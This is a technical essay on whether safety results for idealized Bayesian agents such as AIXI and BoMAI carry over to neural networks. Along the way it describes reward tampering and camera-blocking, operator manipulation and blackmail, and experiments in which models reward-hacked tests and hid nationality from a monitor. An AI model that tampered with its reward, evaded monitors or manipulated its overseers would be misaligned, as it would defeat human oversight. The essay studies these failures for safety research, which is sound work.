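# Whether safety guarantees for idealized Bayesian agents carry over to neural networks trained by gradient descent

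## Idealized agents, trained networks and what a transfer would require

An idealized Bayesian agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker with unlimited computation. It assigns an exact probability to every hypothesis in some class, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation, and uses them to choose its actions. Researchers have proved safety theorems about some agents of this type. The AI systems in use are neural networks, whose numerical parameters are set by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections. A theorem about the agent applies to the network only if a further argument connects the two. "Transfer" here means carrying over such a result, in whole or in part. How much transfers depends on what the proofs assume about the agent and how closely a trained network meets those assumptions.

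### Prediction with a mixture of hypotheses

A Bayesian predictor starts from a class of hypotheses. Each hypothesis ν is a complete rule: given everything observed so far, it assigns a probability to whatever might come next. The predictor also has a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight w(ν) before any data arrive, and the weights sum to one. After the data x, each hypothesis has a new weight, proportional to its old weight times the probability that it gave to x:

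w(ν | x) = w(ν) ν(x) / Σ w(ν′) ν′(x)

These new weights form the posterior. To forecast, the predictor averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses, each counted by its posterior weight. The average is the Bayes mixture, for which the literature writes ξ:

ξ(next | x) = Σ w(ν | x) ν(next | x)

Suppose a machine emits a 0 or a 1 every second, and the class contains three hypotheses about it. "Fair" assigns probability 0.5 to a 1, "High" assigns 0.8 and "Low" assigns 0.2. The mixture initially assigns probability 0.5 to a 1, given the priors in the table. The machine then emits three 1s in a row.

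| Hypothesis | Chance of a 1 | Prior | Probability of 1, 1, 1 | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.325 |
| High | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.512 | 0.1280 | 0.665 |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.0020 | 0.010 |

The products sum to 0.1925, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The mixture's probability of another 1 is now 0.325 × 0.5 + 0.665 × 0.8 + 0.010 × 0.2, or about 0.70.

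We can add a fourth hypothesis, "High until noon", which agrees with High all morning and assigns probability 0.2 to a 1 afterwards. Every observation before noon multiplies the weights of High and High until noon by the same factor, so their ratio stays at its prior value no matter how many observations the morning contains. The afternoon is an unfamiliar situation, which here means an input unlike the data so far, on which hypotheses that fit the data equally well may disagree.

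The guarantees of Bayesian prediction rest on realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis μ is in the class and has positive prior weight w(μ). The probability ξ(x) that the mixture assigns to any data x is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w(μ) μ(x), so ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) μ(x) for sequences of any length. The usual way to turn this into a bound on error is to use the KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution q departs from a distribution p by averaging ln(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p. The inequality implies that the KL divergence of the mixture from the truth, summed over the whole infinite sequence, is at most ln(1/w(μ)). If High is the true hypothesis in the three-way example, its prior of 0.25 limits the total to ln 4, about 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Because the total over infinitely many steps is finite, the error per step must approach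 zero. If w(μ) is zero, the inequality reduces to ξ(x) ≥ 0 and gives no bound on the error.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, call this assumption "Prior Support", and all their results about their agent's competence depend on it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use the older name "grain of truth". They point out that when the assumption holds, predictions converge even in a world whose future differs from its past. Most theory of reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, has to assume that there are no such differences.

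### The universal prior and AIXI

A hypothesis class is most likely to include the truth if it includes nearly every hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical theory of induction by programs in the 1960s, used the class of every hypothesis that a computer program can express. The universal prior gives a hypothesis the weight 2 to the power of minus the length of its program in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The length of the shortest program that produces or decides a thing is its Kolmogorov complexity, K. A world that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior weight of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but by the inequality above, this is enough to limit the predictor's total excess error to about 100 bits for all time. The number of outright mistakes is also bounded. If a predictor that knew the true process would make E errors, Solomonoff's makes at most E plus a term of the order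 of √E. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) restates this result, which is Marcus Hutter's.

AIXI is Hutter's extension of this predictor to an agent. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. The hypotheses are now possible environments, programs that map the history and the agent's actions to probabilities of percepts, and ξ is the universal mixture of them all. Given a history h, and a lifetime with a fixed last step, AIXI takes the action

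a* = arg maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · ( r + V(hae) )

Here V(hae) is the value of the best continuation from the lengthened history, computed by the same rule one step later, and it is zero after the last step. For each action, the agent adds the reward of every percept that might follow to V(hae) and averages these sums, weighted by the percepts' probabilities under the mixture. It takes the action with the highest average. Exploration needs no separate rule because an action that yields information raises the value of later choices, which the formula already includes.

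No program can carry this out, because computing ξ exactly would require knowing what every program eventually outputs, and no general procedure can determine even whether a program ever stops. Running more programs for longer moves the estimate of ξ up towards its true value, but never reveals how far off it still is. A quantity is "limit computable" if some algorithm's successive answers converge on it, even with no signal of when they are close. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to be useful to practical research. AIXI is not, under Hutter's original infinite-horizon definition of value. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and detecting a tie is harder than choosing between unequal values. Another is that the definition conditions on the agent surviving forever. Leike and Hutter show that the agent becomes limit computable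 if value is defined recursively and the agent is allowed to fall short of the optimum by ε. Even then, nobody can bound how fast it converges, so it is still far from an agent that could be built.

The size of the class creates a second difficulty. AIXI's environments are computable but AIXI is not, so Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that the agent has to be larger than its world and made of different stuff. A world that contains another AIXI falls outside AIXI's class, and realizability fails there even though AIXI was designed to secure it. Meulemans and colleagues fix this for a modified agent, using a wider class built on a special kind of oracle, but their fix doesn't reduce the computation required. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter concede that Prior Support demands huge classes, which make their agent intractable. A class small enough to compute over makes the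 work feasible, but it is then doubtful that the class contains the truth.

### How gradient descent sets a network's weights

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as θ. In a language model the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. Training starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes a loss, usually the average of −ln p(actual next token). A network that gave the actual token a probability of 0.25 incurs a loss of 1.39 nats, and one that gave it 0.5 incurs 0.69. The program then calculates the gradient, which shows for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves all the weights a small distance downhill:

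θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where η is the step size and L the loss. After very many repetitions the program stops and keeps the last θ.

This procedure is connected to Bayesian prediction. The average loss equals the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence of the network from the process that generated the data, so lowering the loss lowers that divergence. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a language model is not explicitly Bayesian, but that its objective is the right one from a Bayesian point of view. Experiments are needed to determine whether the trained network approximates Bayesian inference.

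Gradient descent produces a single set of weights rather than a posterior over hypotheses. A network trained on many machines like the one above might well answer 0.70 after three 1s, matching the mixture exactly, but nobody could inspect it and find the 0.665 posterior probability of High. Its forecast for the afternoon would also be a single number, which would not show whether the hypotheses that fitted the morning agree about the afternoon. Several of the provably safe designs use the posterior probabilities of individual hypotheses or the spread of their forecasts. A theorem about such a design therefore relies on quantities that a trained network does not expose and may not contain.

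AIXI and current language-model agents also differ in how they get from prediction to action. AIXI uses its predictions to plan every action. Developers of current language-model agents first train a predictor, then adjust its weights by reinforcement learning to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Meulemans and colleagues remark that this treats the predictor only as a starting point for the policy (the rule that maps histories to actions) and does not use its forecasts for planning. The reward shapes the weights during training, but the finished network's computation need not include it.

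Inner misalignment occurs when a learned model pursues a goal other than the one it was trained on. A network rewarded for reaching a green door at the end of a corridor may have learned to reach green things, or the ends of corridors, and both goals earn the same training reward as long as the door is always green and at the end. AIXI has no such gap because it is defined as maximizing the expected sum of rewards. In the discussion under *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, an essay that defends the use of AIXI in safety research, one commenter argues that the model therefore fails to capture the problem. A reply suggests a partial analogue in the prior. If a hypothesis has too much initial weight, AIXI could remain wrong about where its reward comes from, and from outside that might look much like pursuit of the wrong goal. The analogy is only partial, as the reply grants, because AIXI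 would still be maximizing expected reward, whereas nobody can be sure that a trained network is doing so.

### The incentive to take control of the reward

The safe designs respond to a worry about agents that do maximize reward and are good at it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that when people send a large reward to signal that the world is in a satisfactory state, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. Cohen and Hutter give an example in an article carried by The Decoder. A box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and the agent reads the number through a camera. Past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera sees. A capable agent can test which one matters by holding a sheet of paper with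 a different number in front of the lens. The reward matches the number the camera sees, so the agent's best plan from then on is to secure the camera's input permanently, against people as well as accidents. For AIXI, the conclusion follows almost directly from the definition. As Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter put it, the hypothesis that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer is computable and true, so it will probably come to dominate the posterior, and if some course of action would let AIXI seize control of the key, AIXI will find it.

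For advanced agents in general, the argument has six premises, which Cohen defends in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The first four are that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a human, rationally weighs the gains and losses from learning, has no strong prior bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical signal, and can test that hypothesis while giving up little. The other two are that intervention is possible unless some theoretical argument rules it out, and that an advanced agent beats a weaker one at any game it can win. A designer can try to make the agent safe by breaking a premise. For example, an agent that plans only a short way ahead gives up a larger share of everything it cares about when it experiments, which casts doubt on the fourth premise. The premises can also be disputed. Cohen grants that an agent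 that has only ever seen chessboards would probably have a strong bias towards the intended goal, because a world consisting of a chessboard is much simpler to describe than one containing a computer that scores chess games.

### What could carry over

In the strongest form of transfer, the theorem itself would apply to the network. The network would then have to satisfy the theorem's premises, which require a true posterior over a class of hypotheses that contains the truth and, in most of the results, exact maximization. No network trained by gradient descent meets these conditions for the universal class, because no physical system can.

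The next best outcome is a weakened theorem, which assumes only that the system stays within ε of the posterior prediction, not that it computes it exactly, and whose conclusion gets worse as ε grows. Engineers ordinarily use idealized mathematics this way. For the theorem to be useful, ε must be small in the places where the conclusion needs it to be. According to the reply in the discussion of *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, statements about AIXI can be expected to hold for real systems only "asymptotically" at best, so the hope is to transfer only guarantees that survive constant factors of error.

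Borrowing a design principle from a proof requires less than transferring its guarantee. A developer takes the feature the proof relies on, such as a short planning horizon or a request for help when hypotheses disagree, and builds it into a network. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter suggest that the features that made their agent safe could go into tractable systems, "with proper analysis and justification". That qualification matters because the proof is a reason to expect that the feature might help in a network, but the evidence that it does help has to come from the network itself.

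Last, a result about an idealized agent can carry over as a warning. If an agent with perfect inference and unlimited computation fails in some way, better inference will not fix the failure. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, a viewpoint article in *Communications of the ACM*, defends the study of AIXI for this reason. It compares the work to Butler Lampson's 1973 theoretical models, which identified the "confinement problem" in computer security and gave later researchers something to work on. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument about their own negative result. They argue that Solomonoff's method formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failures deserve attention as learning systems become more careful and open-minded.

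Warnings about idealized agents carry over to trained networks more easily than safety guarantees do. A guarantee fails if the network differs from the ideal agent in any respect on which safety depends, whereas a warning applies if the network resembles the agent in just the respect that causes the problem. That resemblance still needs evidence. For example, if the ideal agent fails because it finds the best possible plan, a network that finds mediocre plans may not fail in the same way.

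### How small errors add up

The basic obstacle to a weakened theorem takes a few lines to derive. Let the total variation distance between two distributions be the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Suppose that after every possible history the network's distribution for the next action lies within total variation ε of the ideal's, and that both face the same environment. One can then simulate the two side by side with shared random numbers, in such a way that at each step they choose differently with probability at most ε. As long as they have not yet differed, their histories are identical and the same bound applies again. They are therefore still identical after T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, and the probability of any event over the whole trajectory differs between them by at most

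1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ ≤ Tε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the simple bound Tε equals 1, which is uninformative because every pair of distributions satisfies it. The sharper expression on the left gives 0.63, which is hardly better as a safety guarantee. No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions, because the distance reaches this value if the ideal never takes a certain action and the network takes it with probability 0.001 at every step.

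Errors grow in the same way in imitation learning, where a program learns to act from an expert's recorded behaviour. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal calculation for a learner that errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers. Its first mistake occurs at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and it loses all the remaining steps. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the expected loss is about 368 steps. The loss grows with the square of the number of steps, T, while Tε is small. The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth without additional assumptions, even if it can query the expert during training. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the corresponding bound for an agent that discounts future reward by a factor γ per step. The imitator's value differs from the expert's by at most 2R/(1 − γ)² times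 the average total variation distance between their policies, where R is the largest possible reward. For γ = 0.999, an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, and an average distance of 0.001, the bound is 2,000R, which is also the largest possible difference between any two policies.

Training lowers a KL divergence, which controls total variation only indirectly. Total variation can be as large as the square root of half the KL divergence, so guaranteeing a total variation of at most 0.001 per token this way would require a KL divergence of at most two millionths of a nat between the ideal predictor and the network. The ideal Bayesian predictor's errors relative to the truth have a finite sum over all time, so almost no error is left to accumulate late in the sequence. If a network has frozen weights and a constant residual error, its total error grows without limit.

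Rare catastrophic actions present a harder problem than accumulation. Suppose that at each step the ideal takes some disastrous action with probability one in a billion, and the network takes it with probability one in a thousand. The two probabilities differ by slightly less than 0.001, so the network passes the test of the previous paragraphs at every step. Over 1,000 steps, however, the ideal has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and the network a 63% chance. This difference has little effect on the training loss, because the KL divergence in the direction that training minimizes is only about 0.001 nats. An average over inputs can hide even larger differences. An average distance of one in a million is compatible with complete disagreement on one input in a million, and one would expect such inputs in unfamiliar situations. Testing is of limited help, because showing with 95% confidence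 that a rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion independent trials without a single occurrence.

A bound on the ratio of the network's probabilities to the ideal agent's would preserve the safety guarantee, whereas a bound on their difference does not. Suppose that on every history the network can reach, the ideal agent's probability of taking the disastrous action is at most one in a billion, and the network's is at most ten times that of the ideal agent. Then the chance of disaster over 1,000 steps is at most 1,000 × 10 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 100,000. Low training loss cannot establish such a bound, because the loss is an average over training inputs, while the bound must hold on every history the network's own actions could produce.

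## A boxed agent that cares only about the current episode

Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, is an idealized Bayesian agent designed to have no reason to seek power. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) worry that a capable reward maximizer would take control of its own reward. BoMAI still maximizes reward, but it counts only reward from the current episode and runs in a sealed space.

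### The room and the episode

The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI displays a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. The operator can leave early by pressing a button, which ends the episode before the door opens and gives the agent zero reward for the remaining steps. The next episode begins once an operator is inside and the door has locked again. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize total reward in the current episode and gives no weight to later episodes.

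The safety argument is that the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, and only after the operator leaves. By then all of the episode's rewards are settled, so no plan that involves the outside world can increase the total the agent maximizes. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "unambitious", and they argue that it would remain so even if it were omniscient and knew exactly how to seize power. The operator is there to let the agent work on tasks that no program can score, such as proposing a research agenda, and not as a safety measure.

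The room limits what the agent has reason to do, but the agent's text can still cause harm once the operator acts on it. The agent earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a fault that people can fix by trial and error, for instance by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last proposal. They take blackmail more seriously, because threatening harm outside the room could earn the agent reward within the episode, and the agent would have no reason to call off the harm afterwards. But they argue that the agent could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving the room.

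### Learning from a mentor

At the start of each episode BoMAI picks the single most probable world-model, a program that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, and plans with that model alone. AIXI, by contrast, plans with the whole mixture. In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the actions instead. The probability of a mentor episode is

p = min{1, η · IG}

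where η is a constant and IG is the expected information gain. To compute IG, the agent considers how a mentor episode might turn out and takes the average KL divergence between the posterior it would then have and the posterior it has now. The posterior covers both the world-models and a class of hypotheses about the mentor's policy.

The results on competence assume realizability for both classes and a prior with finite entropy, which means that the agent has only a finite amount to learn. A mentor episode occurs with probability p and yields IG on average, so each episode contributes at least p · IG to what the agent expects to learn, and this is at least p²/η. The total is finite, so the squares must have a finite sum. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of p² over all episodes is at most

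η · Ent(w) / ( w(πʰ) · w(μ) )

where Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, and the denominator holds the prior weights of the mentor's true policy and of the true environment. The mentor's role therefore dwindles, though it need not end. If p were 1/i in episode i, the squares would sum to about 1.64, while the expected number of mentor episodes would keep growing, to about 14 in the first million.

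Cohen and colleagues then show that the chosen model's predictions converge on the truth, both for the mentor's behaviour and for the agent's own. It follows that, with probability 1, BoMAI's expected reward per episode is at least as high as the mentor's in the limit. They call this human-level intelligence and speculate that the agent would do far better, since no human learns everything that can be learned from what humans observe. The theorem doesn't bound how long any of this takes. The agent also can't use its expected information gain to calculate how wrong its predictions might still be.

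### When a model ties reward to the outside world

The argument about the room describes the real world, but BoMAI plans with its model of the world, and an accurate model can still be dangerous. After the operator types a reward, the computer stores it in a memory cell. In world-model A, the reward is the number the operator types, while in world-model B, it is the number the memory cell ends up holding. The two models make identical predictions as long as nobody has altered the cell.

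Under B, an episode's rewards are not settled when the door opens, because someone could still change the stored number. An agent that planned with B might therefore trick the operator into starting some process outside that leads to tampering with the computer. The room would then fail to remove the agent's incentive to influence the outside world. Accurate prediction cannot rule B out, just as a morning's data could not distinguish "High" from "High until noon" in the earlier example. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that a reassuring causal diagram does not by itself show that an agent will behave well.

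They therefore build the preference for A into the prior. Each world-model is a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It has one work tape with ℓ cells and another that is endless but can be used only between episodes. A model that updates the outside world between episodes can do so on the endless tape. If the outside world has to change during the episode and affect the reward, the model must fit that computation into the ℓ cells as well. The prior weight of a model is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If A needs 1,000 cells and B needs 1,010, this factor favours A by about 1,000 to one with β = 0.5, and by ten billion to one with β = 0.1. A keeps its advantage because the data never favour B.

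### The space assumption

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model "benign" if the reward it predicts matches some feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. Model A is benign and model B is not. The safety result depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that every sufficiently accurate non-benign model uses more space than the true model. A model is sufficiently accurate if, under the agent's own policy, its predictions for the entire future are within a small total variation distance ε of the truth. Without this accuracy condition, a non-benign model could save memory by representing the room less accurately.

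Under the assumption, the probability that BoMAI's chosen model is benign in every episode from some point on approaches 1 as β approaches 0. This follows because the chosen model is, with probability 1, eventually accurate to within ε, and the probability that it eventually uses no more space than the true model approaches 1 as β shrinks. By the assumption, any model that meets both conditions is benign.

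This result doesn't specify how small β must be for a desired level of safety, or how many episodes must pass before the agent is safe. For the period before that point, Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument. They expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there.

A severe penalty also weakens the results on competence. If the true model needs 1,000 cells, halving β reduces its prior weight by a factor of roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and that weight is in the denominator of the bound on the mentor's involvement. The bound remains finite but becomes too large to be useful for estimating how long the agent will need its mentor.

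To support the assumption, Cohen and colleagues tested a looser claim, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. For each task, they found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. They measured network size by the width of the widest hidden layer, and task size by the number of variables in the task's state.

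| State variables | Width of the widest layer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 |
| 8 | 64 and 128 (two tasks) |
| 11 | 64 and 110 (two tasks) |
| 24 | 400 and 1,600 (two tasks) |

Width rises with size, but ten points from a leaderboard are weak evidence. People who post solutions seldom look for the smallest network that works, and the widths for the two tasks with 24 variables differ by a factor of four. The assumption also concerns a different comparison, between a model of the room and a model of the same room plus part of the outside world. Cohen and colleagues say this comparison should be tested next and write that they "certainly do not claim to settle the matter". Their 2021 journal version refines the prior so that it also penalizes the number of internal states in the machine, but it reports the same ten data points.

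### Which parts a network could use

Nobody can build BoMAI itself, but Cohen and colleagues argue that its design could still help a practical successor. They compare it with minimax, which searches every line of play in a game to its end. Minimax is impractical for chess or Go, but they doubt that anyone could have conceived of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, without it. Once people can approximate general intelligence, they write, "a design for unambitiousness will abruptly become (quite) relevant". Some features of BoMAI's design depend more on the idealized agent than others.

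The schedule for calling the mentor depends heavily on the agent being Bayesian, because computing the information gain (IG) requires a posterior over world-models and policies, which a trained network does not expose. In this design, though, the mentor contributes to competence, and the safety theorem does not assume that the mentor has good judgement.

The memory penalty has no obvious counterpart in gradient training. The penalty works by ranking complete world-models, and it counts only the memory they use during an episode. A network's limited working memory somewhat resembles the tape with ℓ cells, but gradient descent adjusts one set of weights and never ranks world-models against each other. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which favours simpler networks, but it applies to everything the network computes, not just to computation about the outside world. A network trained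 on reward may not even contain a separate world-model to penalize. The problem of A and B is still a possible source of inner misalignment, because both fit every reward the network received.

The incentive argument is the part that carries over most easily because it does not depend on Bayesian inference. It assumes only that some process selects actions for their effect on rewards in the current episode, and that the outside world cannot change those rewards. A developer can meet the first condition in ordinary reinforcement learning by never crediting an action with a reward that arrives after the episode ends.

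### A test on language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action for its own reward plus all the rewards that later follow from it. MONA favours the action that maximizes

r(instant) + r(approval)

where the second term is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must give this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can then carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. To implement the method, Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded episode into single steps and apply the usual training update to each one separately. The target is "multi-step reward hacking", in which an agent earns high reward in an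 unwanted way by using an early step to prepare a later one.

They also prove a theorem about incentives, using the same kind of causal diagram that Cohen and colleagues drew for BoMAI. In these diagrams, an agent has an incentive to control a variable if a causal path runs from its action through that variable to something it is optimizing. An agent trained in the ordinary way has an incentive to control every later state and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval, so it may still try to mislead the overseer about the present step. The proof uses no prior or posterior, but it does assume that the agent optimizes the stated objective, and Cohen and colleagues' warning about reassuring diagrams applies here too.

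In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems, held back 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA model's code called the sorting function. The MONA model earned less training reward but did better on the independent tests.

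In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the synthetic data, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality in every case and cash flow in 70% of cases. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Over five runs, the model given ordinary training scored above 0.4, while the penalty from a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 1. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones. Its performance dropped sharply when Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change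 did not affect its performance.

The third experiment resembles the tampering that BoMAI's designers feared. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the first box go in. The agent can score twice by parking one box in front of the camera. Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy for different planning horizons. The agent pushed in a single box, as intended, when it had a horizon of one step and good approval, but it learned to block the camera with longer horizons. A small neural network trained by reinforcement learning behaved the same way. MONA training also stopped a network that had started out always blocking the camera from doing so, which suggests that the method does more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

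In the loan task, the hidden signals came back when Farquhar and colleagues let consequences affect the approval. They replaced the overseer's judgement of a summary with the reward that a frozen copy of the model earned when it decided from that summary. BoMAI's door is also meant to keep consequences out, by fixing the reward before anything that follows from the episode can affect it.

MONA can reduce performance. In the loan task, the MONA agent stopped at 0.4 where ordinary training went higher, but that loss was intended. In other tasks, MONA could lose reward by missing good strategies that no overseer would have recognized. Farquhar and colleagues say it would have had difficulty finding "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which experts first took for a blunder. They also prove that a MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval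 equals the value that the expert would go on to achieve. This result resembles BoMAI's mentor theorem and depends just as much on exact optimization. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where developers can still detect and patch reward hacking.

These experiments support the incentive argument in small settings built to exhibit the problem, and the language-model episodes had only two steps. In a fourth environment, where two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions, ordinary training never settled on the collusion that MONA was meant to prevent, so the environment could not test whether MONA prevents it. Farquhar and colleagues have released the grid-world code, but the two language-model experiments are harder for outsiders to repeat exactly because the training involved proprietary details.

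The MONA paper also states that the method guarantees nothing, even with perfect optimization. An agent may take the first step of a reward hack because that step is rewarded immediately, and then exploit the position it has reached. A network may also have acquired long-term goals from another part of its training. MONA does nothing to prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer.

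### The box as an assumption

BoMAI's argument also requires a room that is actually sealed. Cohen and colleagues sketch one that a large company could afford. It is a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around each inner layer and a metal cage to block radio signals. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. They argue that such a room could keep the information escaping during an episode below a chosen number of bits, given assumptions about physics and about what the operator can do with only a body and clothes.

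Developers of current agents rely on much weaker barriers, usually software, and many agents need outside access to do their work. In 2026 agents under test reached systems outside their intended isolation, so it is an assumption that the box will hold. If it fails during an episode, outside events can affect the agent's remaining rewards, and an agent that cares only about the current episode again has a reason to influence those events.

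MONA does not put the agent in a sealed room, but limiting the size of each step partly replaces that safeguard. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. They add that nobody knows how small that would have to be for a system with strongly superhuman abilities.

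## Agents that turn cautious in unfamiliar situations

BoMAI's safety depends on a sealed room, and most useful work takes place outside one. Another family of designs lets the agent act in the open world but makes it hesitate before doing anything new. The caution is meant to keep the agent out of traps, which are mistakes it cannot recover from and so cannot safely learn to avoid by experience. Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes "ergodicity", which means roughly that the agent can always get back to where it was, and can therefore learn by trying everything. *Announcing AIXI Labs*, which introduces a laboratory for safety research on AIXI, objects that this assumption ignores catastrophic traps, and that the central question of alignment is how agents generalize around them.

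### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized Bayesian agent that plans for bad cases. The agent has a posterior over a countable class of world-models. At each step it selects models in order of posterior weight, highest first, until their weights sum to more than a fixed fraction β, for example 0.95. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected discounted reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that any selected model predicts. It then follows the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

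Suppose three models remain, and the agent is comparing a familiar plan with a new one.

| World-model | Posterior | Value of the familiar plan | Value of the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 |

An agent that averages over the models gives the new plan a value of about 0.87 and adopts it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers only models 1 and 2. The new plan's worst value under these models is 0.8, so this agent adopts it too. With β = 0.98, the pessimistic agent also considers model 3, which lowers the new plan's worst value to 0, so it keeps to the familiar plan.

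An agent like this explores very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor who can choose actions on its behalf. To decide whether to call the mentor, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor's policy from its posteriors, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It hands over control if the result exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin. It also hands over control whenever its pessimistic value is exactly 0, which means every available plan is worthless according to at least one plausible model. The operators must keep actual rewards above some small positive number so that the pessimistic value eventually stops being 0.

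The mentor sets a minimum level for the agent's performance but does not supervise it, whereas several earlier designs have a human watch the agent and intervene. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person who can be trusted never to cause some complicated failure may still not recognize the steps towards it when an agent takes them.

If the agent's classes of environments and mentor policies include the true ones, then with probability 1 the agent's value is at least as high as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of calling the mentor approaches zero. The proof does not give rates of convergence. It compares the two values from the history the agent has already produced, so an agent that has fallen into a trap can match a mentor who would be equally stuck there. This result alone therefore does not show that the agent avoids traps.

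### Events without precedent

The safety theorem fills that gap. An event E is any set of histories that end in an action, such as "the agent has just pressed the red button". Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a world that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. The theorem states that, over the agent's whole lifetime, the probability that the agent itself causes E for the first time is at most

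(1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of this imaginary world. If E ever happens, then it is probably the mentor who chose the action that brought it about.

The proof works because μ and μ_E assign identical probabilities to every history in which E has not happened, so evidence gathered before E never changes the ratio of their weights, as with "High" and "High until noon". As long as μ_E is in the agent's set of plausible models, any plan that begins by causing E has a worst value of 0. The agent will prefer some other action or, if every plan has a worst value of 0, call the mentor. Protection lapses only if the posterior weight of μ, and with it that of μ_E, falls so low that μ_E drops out of the set. Bayesian updating makes this unlikely. For instance, the probability that the true hypothesis's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1%.

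The designers don't have to define the bad outcome for the agent. They only have to choose a class of world-models rich enough to contain μ_E. Cohen and Hutter do this by including every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. The theorem then covers every event that a program can recognize within similar limits.

The theorem concerns actions that complete E immediately, so it does not directly address disasters that unfold slowly. In an online summary with the same title as the paper, Cohen (2020) notes that "the agent takes an action that will eventually cause E" is itself an event, so in principle the theorem applies to it. But to recognize this event, a program would have to predict the action's consequences, which is harder than recognizing E when it occurs and may require more computation than the class allows.

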